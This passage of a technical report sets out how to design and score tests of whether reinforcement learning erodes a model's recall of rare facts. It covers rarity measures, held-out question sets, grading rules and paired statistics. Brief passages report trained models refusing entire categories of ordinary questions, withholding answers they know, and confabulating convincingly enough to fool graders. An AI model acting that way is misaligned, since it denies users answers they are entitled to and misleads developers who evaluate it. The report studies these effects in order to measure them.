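| 8B | Tülu 3 | 68.2 | 29.1 |
| 70B | Llama 3.1 Instruct | 85.3 | 46.4 |
| 70B | Hermes 3 | 80.4 | 48.1 |
| 70B | Tülu 3 | 83.1 | 46.5 |
| 70B | Nemotron | 83.8 | 36.4 |

At 8 billion parameters, Meta's Instruct model scored 3 points higher than Tülu 3 on MMLU but nearly 9 points lower on PopQA. The Nemotron result is closer to a before-and-after comparison, because its developers made it by further training Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Nemotron scored 1.5 points lower than the original model on MMLU and 10 points lower on PopQA. On AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's responses, the score rose from 33.4% to 66.1%.

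This could be the pattern the confabulation view predicts, or an effect of the test. Lambert and colleagues graded PopQA by exact match and showed the models 15 worked examples of the expected format. They warn that many of the lowest scores in their comparison come from models that did not follow such a format or that repeated themselves. Nemotron may therefore have lost marks for adding unwanted explanations to right answers, as the model in *Knowing but Not Saying* did.

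Ettinger and colleagues tested ten models with 27 to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and PopQA. The correlation between the two scores, calculated from their published results, is about −0.4. With only ten models, a correlation of this size could be due to chance, but it provides no evidence that higher MMLU scores go with better recall. The model with the highest PopQA score, OLMo 2 32B Instruct at 37.2%, scored 77.1% on MMLU. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 88.0% on MMLU and had the lowest PopQA score, 26.7%.

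MMLU is a better guide to recall of obscure facts when models differ mainly in size. The 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model scored 83.1% on MMLU and 46.5% on PopQA, compared with 68.2% and 29.1% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Larger Olmo 3 models also did better on both benchmarks. Size probably helps with both exam questions and obscure facts, whereas post-training can improve one without the other. Developers therefore can't assume that the two scores will rise together during reinforcement learning because they did so with model size.

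## Building a held-out test of rare facts

Developers need a dedicated test to find out whether reinforcement learning has reduced a model's recall of rare facts. Its questions must be about entities that really are rare, and each must have one answer that a grader can check. Neither the reward model nor the policy may train on these questions. The test also needs questions about common entities, because if accuracy fell equally on both, the loss is not specific to rare facts.

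### Measuring rarity

Recall depends on how often a fact appears in pre-training, so the most direct measure of rarity is the number of training documents that mention the fact. Most developers keep their corpora private, though, and counting is laborious even when the text is open. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted names in the 7.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) used to train two OLMo models. Indexing the text took seven days on 16 large machines, and the project used about 100 terabytes of storage. Ambiguous names can also inflate the counts. The alias "us" can mean the United States but matches many unrelated sentences, so the researchers used GPT-4.1 to filter out such aliases.

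Wikipedia page views are the usual substitute for corpus counts, since anyone can look them up, whichever model they want to test. Mozafari and colleagues compared page views with corpus counts for 2,000 people, places, organisations, works of art and products, and found an average rank correlation of 0.755. Among the 200 rarest entities of each type, the correlation averaged only 0.10 and was slightly negative for places.

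The researchers kept only the 200 most-mentioned and 200 least-mentioned entities of each type, which makes the overall correlation look stronger than it would with the middle included. Within the rarest group, the counts may vary too little to produce a strong correlation. Still, page views seem useful for separating an obscure village from a capital city, but not for telling which of two obscure villages is rarer. They also jump when an entity is in the news, so the count should stop at the date the training corpus ends.

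A third measure is the number of links an entity has in a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triples such as (*Dune*, author, Frank Herbert). In Wikidata, the largest open one, 62% of entities have fewer than 20 statements and only 5% have 50 or more, according to *Beyond Questions* (2026). There is no agreed cut-off for rarity. Kumar, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Question-Answer Generation for Long-Tail Knowledge*, used fewer than three links for their rarest group and concede that any limit is arbitrary. Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues (2026), in *TailNLG*, set a separate cut-off for each category of entity because some categories have many more links than others. Links show how much editors have recorded about an entity, not how much people read or write about it. An automatic import could give a village dozens of links although hardly anyone has written about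 it.

Researchers can also estimate how familiar a name is from the model's own probabilities. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) averages the log-probabilities a model assigns to a name's tokens. Across 22 models, this measure's correlation with page views averaged 0.70. But a film called *Black* will score as familiar because the word is common. The probabilities are also unavailable for many closed models.

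| Measure | What it captures | Main weakness | Available for closed models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus counts | Exposure during pre-training | Cost, ambiguous names | Only by using an open corpus as a stand-in |
| Page views | Public interest | Poor at ranking rare entities | Yes |
| Knowledge-graph links | How much editors have recorded | Automatic imports, uneven categories | Yes |
| Probability of the name | The model's familiarity with the name | Names made of common words | Often not |

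These measures usually describe the entity in the question, but the answer can be rare or common too. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, counted how many facts in a graph of 432,562 point to the same answer. By this measure, an unknown poet's birth in Paris is a popular fact. They fine-tuned four models on false facts, such as Lyon being the capital of France, and then tested connected facts that the models had answered correctly before. In all four models, facts with popular answers were more likely to turn wrong than facts with unpopular ones. The training was supervised and deliberately taught errors, so the pattern may not hold for reinforcement learning. The result is still a good reason to record the popularity of the answer as well as that of the subject.

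A developer with access to the corpus should sort entities by how many documents mention them. For a closed model, it is safer to require several signs of rarity, such as few page views, few links and an article in only one language.

### Choosing facts and writing questions

A good test fact has a single answer that will not change. The author of a novel usually qualifies, but the manager of a football club does not because clubs change managers. Test builders have taken such facts from databases, asked people to write questions, or had a language model draft questions from documents.

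PopQA comes from a database. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, chose 16 relations from Wikidata and wrote a template for each, such as "Who was the director of [title]?" They filled the templates with entities to make about 14,000 questions. Sampling at random would have produced almost nothing but obscure entities, so they gave better-known ones an advantage, keeping a candidate only if

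f > exp(8R − 6),

where f is how often the entity's names occur in an 800-megabyte sample of web text, and R is a random number between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is always above zero, so PopQA contains no entity whose names are missing from that sample. If f is a simple count, a name that occurs once has a 75% chance of passing, and one that occurs eight times always passes. PopQA therefore reaches less far into obscurity than its reputation as a long-tail test suggests.

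Templates keep the wording constant, but they can produce ambiguous questions. One model answered "France" to "In what country is Pierre?" and was marked wrong because the question referred to the city in South Dakota. Some relations are also easy to guess. Mallen and colleagues found that models often answer "red" when asked for a colour, and that accuracy on "In what country is [place]?" was high even for obscure places. Another dataset, EntityQuestions, asks for the capital of the canton of Marseille-Belsunce, where the answer, Marseille, is in the question.

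*Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) drew on more databases. Its 18,171 questions cover films from IMDb, books from Goodreads, academic research, and general knowledge from DBpedia, a knowledge graph built from Wikipedia. The researchers wrote 30 question templates by hand for the three specialist subjects and corrected 393 more that ChatGPT drafted for DBpedia. They left out attributes that change, such as a rocket's latest launch, and added details such as a book's publication year to ambiguous names.

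The Head-to-Tail benchmark ranks entities by popularity and divides them into a head, a torso and a tail, each with a third of the total popularity. It measures popularity by votes, ratings or citations where possible, and otherwise by the number of facts or works recorded. By IMDb votes, the head contains 767 titles, the torso 4,113 and the tail more than 7.5 million. The tail includes both moderately known films and very obscure ones, so a test needs to divide it further to show which rare facts a model has lost.

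People wrote the 4,326 questions in OpenAI's SimpleQA, and each question has at least two web pages, supplied by different people, to support its answer. According to Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, the writers repeated themselves. For example, 119 questions ask when various Colombian municipalities were founded, and a third of the whole set asks for a date. Haas and colleagues reduced it to 1,000 questions in these steps:

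| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 |
| Keep one question for each source page | 3,095 |
| Remove questions with very similar meanings | 2,871 |
| Remove questions with very similar words | 2,664 |
| Remove questions whose sources restrict AI companies' use of their pages | 1,855 |
| Balance the topics and types of answer | 1,218 |
| Remove questions whose sources conflict | 1,073 |
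| Remove the easiest questions | 1,000 |

They also replaced single numerical answers with acceptable ranges. For the longitude of Lilongwe, for instance, any answer from 33.7586 to 33.8022 degrees is accepted.

For *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Jackson, Keating and colleagues had GPT-5 write and revise 6,000 questions from authoritative sources, covering 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The system rewrote or discarded questions that had several possible answers or made sense only with the source text. For example, it narrowed a question about a contract-law case by adding the court and the year. This method is quick to extend to new subjects, but the questions test specialist knowledge more than knowledge of rare entities. One asks for the heating value of coal coke, a well-known material.

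### Questions selected because models failed them

SimpleQA, SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience select questions for difficulty, whereas PopQA and Head-to-Tail select them by entity popularity. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a closed-book test that also selects for difficulty, using questions of wide public interest that were hard for open models. A hard question need not concern a rare entity. For example, the exact longitude of Lilongwe is obscure, but the city itself is not, since it is the capital of Malawi.

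Choosing questions that a model got wrong also distorts later comparisons. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of correctly answering each of 1,000 questions, and a developer keeps the 700 or so that it gets wrong on one attempt. The model's initial score on these is zero, but it will get about 210 right on a second attempt even without more training. A developer who trained the model between the two attempts might credit the training with the whole gain.

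If the model doesn't know the answers before training, the test can't measure forgetting. Yang and colleagues' models answered about 4% to 5% of SimpleQA questions correctly before training, so forgetting all of those answers would have lowered their scores by no more than about 5 percentage points.

Choosing questions that a model fails also raises the share of bad questions. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reference answers are wrong, and a model correctly answers 60% of the other 950 questions. It will fail about 380 of those and be marked wrong on nearly all of the 50. Wrong reference answers then account for about 12% of the failures, up from 5% of the original set. Haas and colleagues favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong, and later removed 145 of 1,218 questions because their sources were conflicting or ambiguous. The selection may have contributed to these problems, although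 SimpleQA's writers had also favoured hard questions.

Filtering questions by one model's mistakes also biases comparisons with other models. If two models each know half the answers but not the same half, keeping only the questions that one missed will make the other look far better. Developers should therefore choose entities by popularity, whether or not any model can answer questions about them. If they need a difficulty filter, they should run it on models they do not plan to compare.

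### Keeping the test out of training

The test facts must appear in the pre-training data, so that the model has something to forget. They are held out only from the reward model's training examples, the policy's training questions and any supervised fine-tuning in between. If the reward model has seen the right answer to a test question, it can grade that answer well even if it grades most rare facts badly. If the policy has been trained on the question, the test measures memorisation.

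Holding out by entity means no test subject appears in the reinforcement learning data, including the long answers that a reward model compares. Holding out by fact means no item in that data asks for or states the tested fact, in any wording or direction. For example, asking who wrote a novel can teach the same fact as asking what its author wrote.

It is better for developers to choose the test entities before building the training data, then remove anything that mentions them from that data. If they instead build the training data first and drop every test question that overlaps with it, they will mostly drop questions about common entities, because those appear in the most data. The remaining questions about common entities will be unusual ones. The same removal rule should apply to entities at every level of popularity. Otherwise, the hold-out itself could cause a difference in results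 between rare and common entities.

Searching for identifiers and alternative names will catch most overlaps by entity, but it will miss questions that describe their subject without naming it. Embeddings help find these by turning each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. Haas and colleagues treated questions with a similarity above 0.77 as too alike, but they were removing repetition within one test. A fixed threshold works badly for finding shared facts, especially when questions follow a template. "In what city was X born?" is very similar to the same question about Y, even though the answers are separate facts. Two differently worded questions about X's birthplace may be much less similar.

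It is therefore better to use the embeddings to make a shortlist and a language-model judge to make the decision, as Yang and colleagues did. For each test question, a program finds the 20 most similar training questions. The judge then reads each pair and its reference answers and decides whether knowing one answer would give away the other. With 1,000 test questions and 50,000 training questions, this takes 20,000 judgements instead of 50 million. Since a judge may confuse obscure people with similar names, developers should add some reworded duplicates of test questions to the training data and count how many the procedure finds.

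Developers can't apply any of this to a finished model whose training data is secret. They can write new questions so that the training data contains no copies of them, but the model may have been trained to recall the same facts in another form.

### Control questions

The first control is a set of common entities with the same relations and wording. Relations differ greatly in difficulty. Kumar and colleagues point out that the side of the road people drive on has only two possible answers, while the "child" relation has about 800,000 in Wikidata. If the rare group contained more questions about driving, rare facts would look easier to recall. Kumar and colleagues therefore gave their two groups the same number of facts for every relation.

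The rest of the prompt should also stay the same before and after training. Sun and colleagues normally showed ChatGPT a general question as a worked example. When they replaced it with one from the same template as the test question, correct answers about tail entities rose from 9.5% to 15.4%, and wrong answers rose from 10.5% to 20.2%. A developer who changed the prompt between tests could easily mistake this kind of shift for an effect of training.

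A second control covers kinds of question that never appeared in reward training. Yue and Vance's models refused whole categories of question after their judges had rejected a few answers in them. The test therefore needs questions about both the relations that the reward covered and new ones. Without the new relations, it cannot show whether a loss extends beyond the covered ones, and without the covered relations, it can miss a lost category altogether. Each question should also carry labels such as country and period so that developers can look for losses in narrower categories.

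The third control uses invented entities. Sun and colleagues' standard prompt includes a question about the capital of an invented country, Wernythedia, as an example where "unsure" is the right reply. Any specific answer to such a question is a confabulation, so there is no risk of a wrong reference answer. The names should resemble those of the real rare entities, or the model may recognise them as inventions. The developers must also search for each name to check that it doesn't belong to a real person or work. A model that abstains on these questions may still abstain too much on real ones, so they cannot replace questions about real rare entities.

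### One design and one question

One design that combines these rules sorts entities into five bands of popularity by average monthly page views: under 50, 50 to 500, 500 to 5,000, 5,000 to 50,000, and more than 50,000. Each band has 200 questions, 50 for each of four relations: the director of a film, the birthplace of a person, the author of a book, and the developer of a video game. The reward model and the policy may train on other questions about directors and birthplaces, but never on questions about authors or game developers. Another 200 questions, also divided equally among the relations, are about invented entities, which brings the total to 1,200.

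With 200 questions in a band, a score of 20% has a standard error of about 2.8 points. For a single relation within the band, with only 50 questions, the standard error is 5.7 points, so that score is weak evidence on its own. Haas and colleagues kept fewer than a quarter of their original questions. Some of their reasons for removing questions would not apply here, but it is still sensible to start with several times as many candidate questions as the test needs.

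PopQA includes the question "Who was the director of *The White Suit*?" The answer is Lazar Ristovski, a Serbian actor who also wrote the film, but in Mallen and colleagues' examples, GPT-3 named Sachin Kundalkar, an Indian director. The page views and training-data overlaps in the table are invented for illustration.

| Filter | What the developer does | Result for *The White Suit* |
|---|---|---|
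| Rarity | Looks up page views, then checks links and languages | 300 views a month and few links, so the second-rarest band |
| Stable answer | Checks that the database lists one director and that the fact can't change | Passes |
| Ambiguity | Searches for similar titles | *The Man in the White Suit* is a 1951 comedy, so the question becomes "Who directed the 1999 film *The White Suit*?" |
| Answer in the question | Looks for the director's name in the title | Passes |
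| Guessing | Asks the starting model about invented Serbian films from 1999 | It never names Ristovski, so the question stays |
| Reference answer | Compares two independent sources | A film database and a festival programme agree |
| Hold-out by entity | Searches all training data for the English title and the original, *Belo odelo* | An essay in the reward model's data mentions the film, so the developer removes the essay |
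| Hold-out by fact | Has a judge read the 20 most similar training questions | One asks who directed Serbia's entry for the 1999 Academy Awards, so the developer removes it |
| Matching | Adds questions with the same wording | The top band asks about the 1997 film *Titanic*, and the invented set about a 1999 film that never existed |

The judge is needed because some questions, like the Academy Awards one, ask for the same fact without mentioning the title. The guessing filter is needed because a model could associate Serbian cinema with Ristovski, who had a small part in *Casino Royale*, without knowing anything about this film. Every other question should use the new wording with the year, even if the film is famous enough to be clear without it.

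### Leaks, wrong answers and Wikipedia's limits

Once a test is public, its questions can end up in training data. Jackson and colleagues published only 600 of their 6,000 questions, chosen so that models score about the same on them as on the full set, and warn that 600 are too few to judge a single field. Half of the 2,104 questions in the FACTS test are private. Developers using the design above could publish the templates and a tenth of the questions. If scores later rise on the public part but not on the private part, the public questions have probably leaked into training data. Developers should replace some of the private questions from time to time, because testing a model through a company's servers reveals the questions to that company.

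Wrong reference answers are probably more common for rare entities, since fewer people check the entries. Kumar and colleagues read 100 answers from their rarest group that an automatic check had marked wrong. Only 45 were plainly the model's mistake. Another 19 were too general or too specific, such as "South Korea" when the reference answer was "Seoul". Badly generated questions accounted for 12, and 12 more were right answers in an unexpected form or alternatives missing from the key. The remaining 12 had other problems, such as unusable source facts. Test builders can reduce these errors by stating the level of detail in the question ("In what city"), listing alternative names, and requiring two independent sources. Any remaining errors will make a loss look smaller than it is. If a tenth of the reference answers are wrong, a real fall of 20 points will appear as about 18.

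Sampling from Wikipedia leaves out anything too obscure to have an article, and the English edition favours English-speaking countries. AA-Omniscience has a similar bias because many of its sources come from the United States and Britain. Draetta and colleagues looked for rare entities with an article in only one of English, Spanish and Italian. Developers could do the same with more languages, and take some of the rarest films and books from IMDb and Goodreads. The films and books would need a separate group because they have no page views to place them in a band.

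If the entities are too obscure, the starting model may know too little about them for the test to detect losses. GPT-4 correctly answered only 11% of Head-to-Tail's questions about tail films and the people who made them, and a small model might answer almost none. Before fixing the bands, developers should test the starting model on a separate sample of entities from each band. If it scores close to zero in the rarest band, they should widen that band to include better-known entities. Dropping the individual questions the model missed would bring back the problems of selecting questions based on a model's answers.

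## Scoring the test and comparing a model before and after training

Developers can ask the model the test questions before and after reinforcement learning and compare the answers. The comparison is harder for rare entities than for common ones because the model abstains more often, its answers vary more between attempts, and graders make more mistakes.

### Grading each answer

The grader should mark each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, because accuracy alone doesn't distinguish confabulations from abstentions. Jackson and colleagues add a fourth grade, partially correct, for accurate answers at the wrong level of detail. In one of their examples, the correct figure is 24.8 and "25" is partially correct. A test of birthplaces needs a similar rule for answers that give the right province but not the town.

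The grader also needs a rule for hedged answers. One of Jackson and colleagues' questions asks who first proposed a philosophical thought experiment about fake barns. If a model answers that it doesn't know but it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, their grader marks the question as not attempted, even though Ginet is correct. A grader without this rule might accept the answer, and training that made the model hedge more would then appear to improve its recall.

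An abstention doesn't always mean that the model lacks a fact. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) compared questions with one right answer, questions with several ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War") and questions too vague to answer. All 16 methods they tried for estimating a model's uncertainty became less reliable when the test included more than single-answer questions. A model that asks which Pierre a question means has responded well, but most graders would mark the question as not attempted. Removing such questions is simpler than grading them.

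### Four scores from the same answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about rare entities. Before training it gets 40 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 40. Afterwards it gets 40 right and 50 wrong, and abstains on 10. With c for correct answers, i for incorrect ones and a for abstentions, the usual scores are:

| Score | Formula | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / (c + i + a) | 40% | 40% |
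| Accuracy on attempted questions | c / (c + i) | 67% | 44% |
| Hallucination rate | i / (i + a) | 33% | 83% |
| Index | 100 · (c − i) / (c + i + a) | 20 | −10 |

The hallucination rate and the index are the ones AA-Omniscience uses. If a test has partially correct answers, they count in every denominator. Accuracy stays the same even though the model has replaced 30 abstentions with wrong answers.

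The hallucination rate can also mislead in the other direction, because it leaves out right answers. If the original model learned to recall 20 of the answers it had abstained on, it would have 60 right answers, 20 wrong answers and 20 abstentions. Its hallucination rate would rise from 33% to 50%, even though it gave no more wrong answers. If it instead withheld 20 answers it knew, the rate would fall to 25%, so the loss would look like an improvement.

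The index weighs answers as Wei and colleagues' truthfulness score does, so its answering threshold is 50%. It can reward a loss on rare entities. A model with 10 right answers, 40 wrong ones and 50 abstentions scores −30, and would raise its score to 0 by refusing everything. When Jackson and colleagues first published their results, a score of 0 would have ranked fourth among 36 models. They suggest that a future version could deduct only half a point for a wrong answer. The model in the table would then fall from 30 to 15, and the answering threshold would be one in three. No single weighting suits every use, so it is best to publish the three counts and let readers apply their own weights.

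### Current scores on AA-Omniscience

Jackson and colleagues work for Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company that keeps the results up to date and now calls the index the Net Score. The company launched *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in October 2026, and the leaders that autumn were Gemini 4 Carbon with 54, Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. This version has 3,000 questions, half as many as the original, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and added new ones, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

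Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its Net Score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrong, which is roughly 69% of those it failed to answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11%. That rate and its Net Score imply that about 59% of its answers were right and 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 therefore answered more questions correctly but usually guessed when it lacked the answer. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but missed the top three, which implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

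The same pattern appeared on the older version of the test. On September 1, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6%, compared with 65.4% and 63.6% for its predecessor, Fable 5. The percentages of right and wrong answers both rose by about 1.8 points, so the index didn't change.

Some answers credited to Claude models came from other models. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Anthropic's safety system had redirected about 8% of tasks in a wider group of tests from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8. These tasks included some AA-Omniscience questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis included the substitute answers in its scores. Vals AI, another evaluator, published one set of scores that included them and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Developers comparing a model with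 an earlier version should turn off this substitution, because otherwise they may measure the wrong model.

All these results concern specialist knowledge, so they are only loosely related to recall of rare entities. They also compare finished products, so they can't show what reinforcement learning did to any of them.

### Comparing the same questions

Comparing a model's answers question by question is more sensitive than comparing its overall accuracy. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions about rare entities, and the model gets 300 right before training. After training, it gets 90 of those wrong but correctly answers 50 that it had missed. Its accuracy falls only from 30% to 26% because the gains offset some of the losses.

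McNemar's test asks whether the changes lean in one direction more than chance would explain. With L for the answers lost and G for those gained, its statistic is

(L − G)² / (L + G) = (90 − 50)² / (90 + 50) = 11.4.

If training had made losses and gains equally likely, a value this large would occur less than once in a thousand tests. The 860 questions on which nothing changed do not affect the statistic.

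The standard error of the change, for n questions, is

√(L + G − (L − G)²/n) / n,

or about 1.2 points. A developer who had only the two averages would have to treat them as independent, which gives a standard error of about 2.0 points. The same 4-point loss would then be on the edge of what chance could produce. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the paired method whenever two models answer the same questions. It gains precision when the models tend to find the same questions easy, as two versions of one model usually do.

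Right and not right are too coarse to explain the loss, so the comparison should also track wrong answers and abstentions. Here is one illustrative way the 1,000 answers could have changed:

| Before training | Right after | Wrong after | Abstained after | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 210 | 30 | 60 | 300 |
| Wrong | 35 | 265 | 100 | 400 |
| Abstained | 15 | 45 | 240 | 300 |
| Total after | 260 | 340 | 400 | 1,000 |

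In this example, every score except accuracy improves. Accuracy on attempted questions rises from 42.9% to 43.3%, the hallucination rate falls from 57% to 46%, and the index rises from −10 to −8. A developer who relied on those three scores would miss the loss. Two-thirds of the lost answers became abstentions, so a forced-answer test on those 60 questions could show whether the model can still produce them.

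Some of the 90 lost answers may be neither forgotten nor withheld, since a model that samples its answers will change some of them by chance. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper about a software library for analysing evaluations, the results of testing one model twice can differ by more than the published gap between two models. To account for this variation, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same model.

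A developer can estimate how many answers change by chance by running the starting model twice. If about 45 answers change from right to wrong between those runs and about 45 change from wrong to right, chance explains a good part of the 90 losses after training and most of the 50 gains. The net loss of 40 is still good evidence of a change, but saying that the model lost 90 facts would be an exaggeration.

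### Rare entities against common ones

A loss on rare entities might be part of a general decline. The same comparison on common entities helps to tell them apart. Suppose that on 1,000 questions about common entities, 40 answers change from right to wrong or to an abstention and 40 change the other way:

| Questions | Lost | Gained | Change in accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 on rare entities | 90 | 50 | −4.0 points | 1.2 points |
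| 1,000 on common entities | 40 | 40 | 0.0 points | 0.9 points |
| Rare minus common | – | – | −4.0 points | 1.5 points |

The bottom row is the best single measure of a loss specific to rare entities. Because the two groups contain different questions, their standard errors combine as √(1.2² + 0.9²), or about 1.5 points. The 95% confidence interval for the extra loss is therefore wide, at about 1.1 to 6.9 points, but it excludes zero.

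Testing each group separately and finding a significant loss only for rare entities does not show that they suffered more, although this inference is common. Suppose rare entities lost 3 points and common ones lost 1.5. With the standard errors above, only the first loss would be significant, but the 1.5-point difference between the losses would be no larger than its own standard error.

A difference in percentage points also depends on how much the model knew before training. If it knew 30% of the rare facts and 80% of the common ones, and then lost a tenth of each, accuracy would fall by 3 points on rare entities and 8 on common ones, so the loss on rare entities would look smaller. Developers should therefore also publish the net loss as a share of the answers that were right before training. In the main example, this is 13% for rare entities (40 of 300) and zero for common ones.

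If answers change as often as in the table, developers need about 1,100 questions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference at the 5% significance level. The 1,200-question design described earlier has only 200 questions in each popularity band, so the standard error of the change within a band is about 2.6 points. This design could detect a 10-point loss but would often miss a 4-point one.

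### Popularity bands and kinds of question

Comparing all rare entities with all common ones can still hide a loss. If accuracy fell by 20 points in the rarest of five equal bands and rose by 5 in each of the others, the average across all five would stay the same. Separate results for each band also give better evidence about the cause. Rare and common entities may differ in country, period or language, but a loss that grows steadily as entities get rarer is harder to attribute to those differences.

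An evaluation should report results for each kind of question, because a model can lose the ability to answer nearly a whole category while its overall scores stay normal, as Yue and Vance's models did with the capitals of former states. It should also report relations that the reward covered separately from those it did not.

Testing more groups increases the chance of a false alarm. Five bands and four relations make 20 groups. If training had no effect and the groups were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one showed a significant change at the 5% level. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides that level by the number of tests, so a change in any one group would have to be significant at the 0.25% level.

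A severe loss in a small group can meet even this standard. Llama knew 11 capitals of former states in Yue and Vance's PopQA test. If a model lost all 11 and gained none, the exact McNemar's test would give such a one-sided result a probability of 2 × (1/2)¹¹, or about 0.1%.

The correction works only if developers choose the groups before they see the results. If they notice afterwards that the model did badly on questions about Serbian films, they should write new questions on the same topic and test the model again. When there are many narrow categories, this is more practical than correcting for every pattern someone might have noticed.

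### Related questions and repeated answers

The standard errors so far assume that questions are independent. Two questions about the same poet are not, because a model that doesn't recognise the name will probably miss both. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which treat related questions as a group. For a change in score dᵢ on each question and an average change d̄, the formula is

standard error = (1/n) · √(Σ over groups of [Σ over questions in the group of (dᵢ − d̄)]²).

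When changes within a group tend to go the same way, the inner sums grow and so does the standard error. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for clustering tripled the standard error of one model's score, from 0.44 to 1.34. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* applies the same idea to differently worded versions of one question. A test that asks for someone's birthplace in four ways still tests only one fact.

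Asking each question several times reduces a different kind of uncertainty. Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts:

variance = (differences between questions + randomness within questions / K) / n,

where K is the number of answers sampled for each question. If the model's chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, sampling two answers instead of one reduces the variance by a third, and sampling four reduces it by half. No number of samples can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest depends on which questions the test happens to include. More questions are therefore often a better use of the budget than more samples, as long as enough good questions exist.

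For rare facts, repeated samples can also reveal a loss of recall even if the right answer was never the model's most probable one.

Miller also advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is, just to make scores more stable. At a temperature of zero, a right answer whose probability rises from 45% to 55% may go from never appearing to always appearing, so small changes in the model can look like facts gained or lost. Artificial Analysis tests ordinary models at zero and most reasoning models at 0.6. If training turned an ordinary model into a reasoning one, a developer who followed this practice would test it at different temperatures before and after training.

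### Repeating the training

A thousand questions can precisely measure how training changed one model, but they give little evidence of what would happen if the training were repeated. When Yue and Vance repeated runs with the same judge, the number of questions about former capitals that the model refused to answer varied widely, and some of their other runs collapsed. Sampling more answers from a single trained model cannot reveal this variation.

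Suppose a developer trains the model five times from the same starting point, changing only the random seed, and finds rare-minus-common differences of −1, −2, −4, −6 and −7 points. The average is −4 points, with a standard error of 1.1 points calculated from the spread between runs. With only five runs, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about −7.2 to −0.8 points. Unlike the earlier interval, which describes a single trained model, this one describes the training method.

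Five runs of a large model may cost more than a developer can afford. Testing saved checkpoints from one run is much cheaper and would show whether recall fell gradually or suddenly, but the checkpoints are not independent runs. A developer with only one run should say so. Developers should also report collapsed runs, even when these are embarrassing or make the average hard to interpret.

### When the test grader makes mistakes

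The test needs its own grader, and the grader's mistakes can hide a real loss or produce a false one. Yue and Vance counted an answer as right if either the answer key or Claude Sonnet 5.5 accepted it. Human annotators agreed with Sonnet's verdicts on 93% of items, which is good, but the 7% disagreement is larger than the 4-point loss in the example. Grading mistakes do little harm if they are equally common before and after training, but a change in how often they occur can be mistaken for an effect of training.

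Reinforcement learning may well change how often the grader makes mistakes. With A and B again standing for the shares of wrong and right answers that the grader accepts, the true accuracy on attempted questions is

(measured accuracy − A) / (B − A).

Suppose a model's measured accuracy is 45% both before and after training, and the grader accepts 90% of right answers both times. Before training, the grader also accepts 10% of wrong answers, so the true accuracy is about 44%. If training makes the model's confabulations more convincing and the grader now accepts 20% of wrong answers, the true accuracy has fallen to about 36%, even though the measured score is the same. We would expect this kind of change under the confabulation view, so developers should not test a model with the judge that supplied its reward, and a grader with the reference answer is safer.

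Changes in wording can also create a false loss. If a trained model phrases its answers in an unfamiliar way, and the grader accepts 80% of its right answers instead of 90%, a model that is right on 30% of rare questions and 80% of common ones will appear to lose 3 points on the rare questions and 8 on the common ones. The rare-minus-common difference will then be wrong by 5 points, which could conceal a real loss on rare entities.

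Lenient grading rules that are harmless for famous people can also fail for obscure ones. Jackson and colleagues' grader accepts misspelled names when they clearly refer to the same person, and accepts "Michelle" as the name of Barack Obama's wife. In an answer about a minor poet, a slightly different surname may belong to someone else, and a first name alone is weak evidence that the model knows the answer.

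To measure these errors, developers can draw random samples of answers from each popularity band, before and after training, and have people check them against sources. The checkers should not know which version of the model gave an answer. If the grader's error rates differ between versions, the formula above can correct the scores, but the corrected scores will be less precise because the error rates are estimates.

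Developers should also keep the original answers so that one grader can mark both sets together. Artificial Analysis (2026) revised several tests in August 2026, including AA-Omniscience, and reported that better grading had slightly raised scores. Fable 5 scored 40 on the AA-Omniscience index in June, and its accuracy and hallucination rate in the September comparison imply a score of about 43. The new grading may explain the rise, although the set of substitute models had also changed by September.

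### Prompts and access to search

The wording of the prompt can change how often a model guesses. AA-Omniscience's prompt tells the model that admitting it doesn't know is better than giving a wrong answer. A model trained to abstain may respond more strongly to this than it did before training, so part of the measured difference could disappear under a neutral prompt. The main comparison should use the prompt closest to how people will use the model. A second prompt that encourages abstention more or less than the first would show how much the result depends on the prompt.

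Training can also change the form of a model's answers even when the prompt stays the same. After training with the OLMo judge, Yue and Vance's Llama model answered Natural Questions in full sentences, which roughly doubled the length of its answers. It also correctly answered a third of the questions it had previously got wrong, which Yue and Vance attribute to the change in form. Setting a short limit on answer length, or requiring exactly one name, makes it easier to distinguish such gains from better recall.

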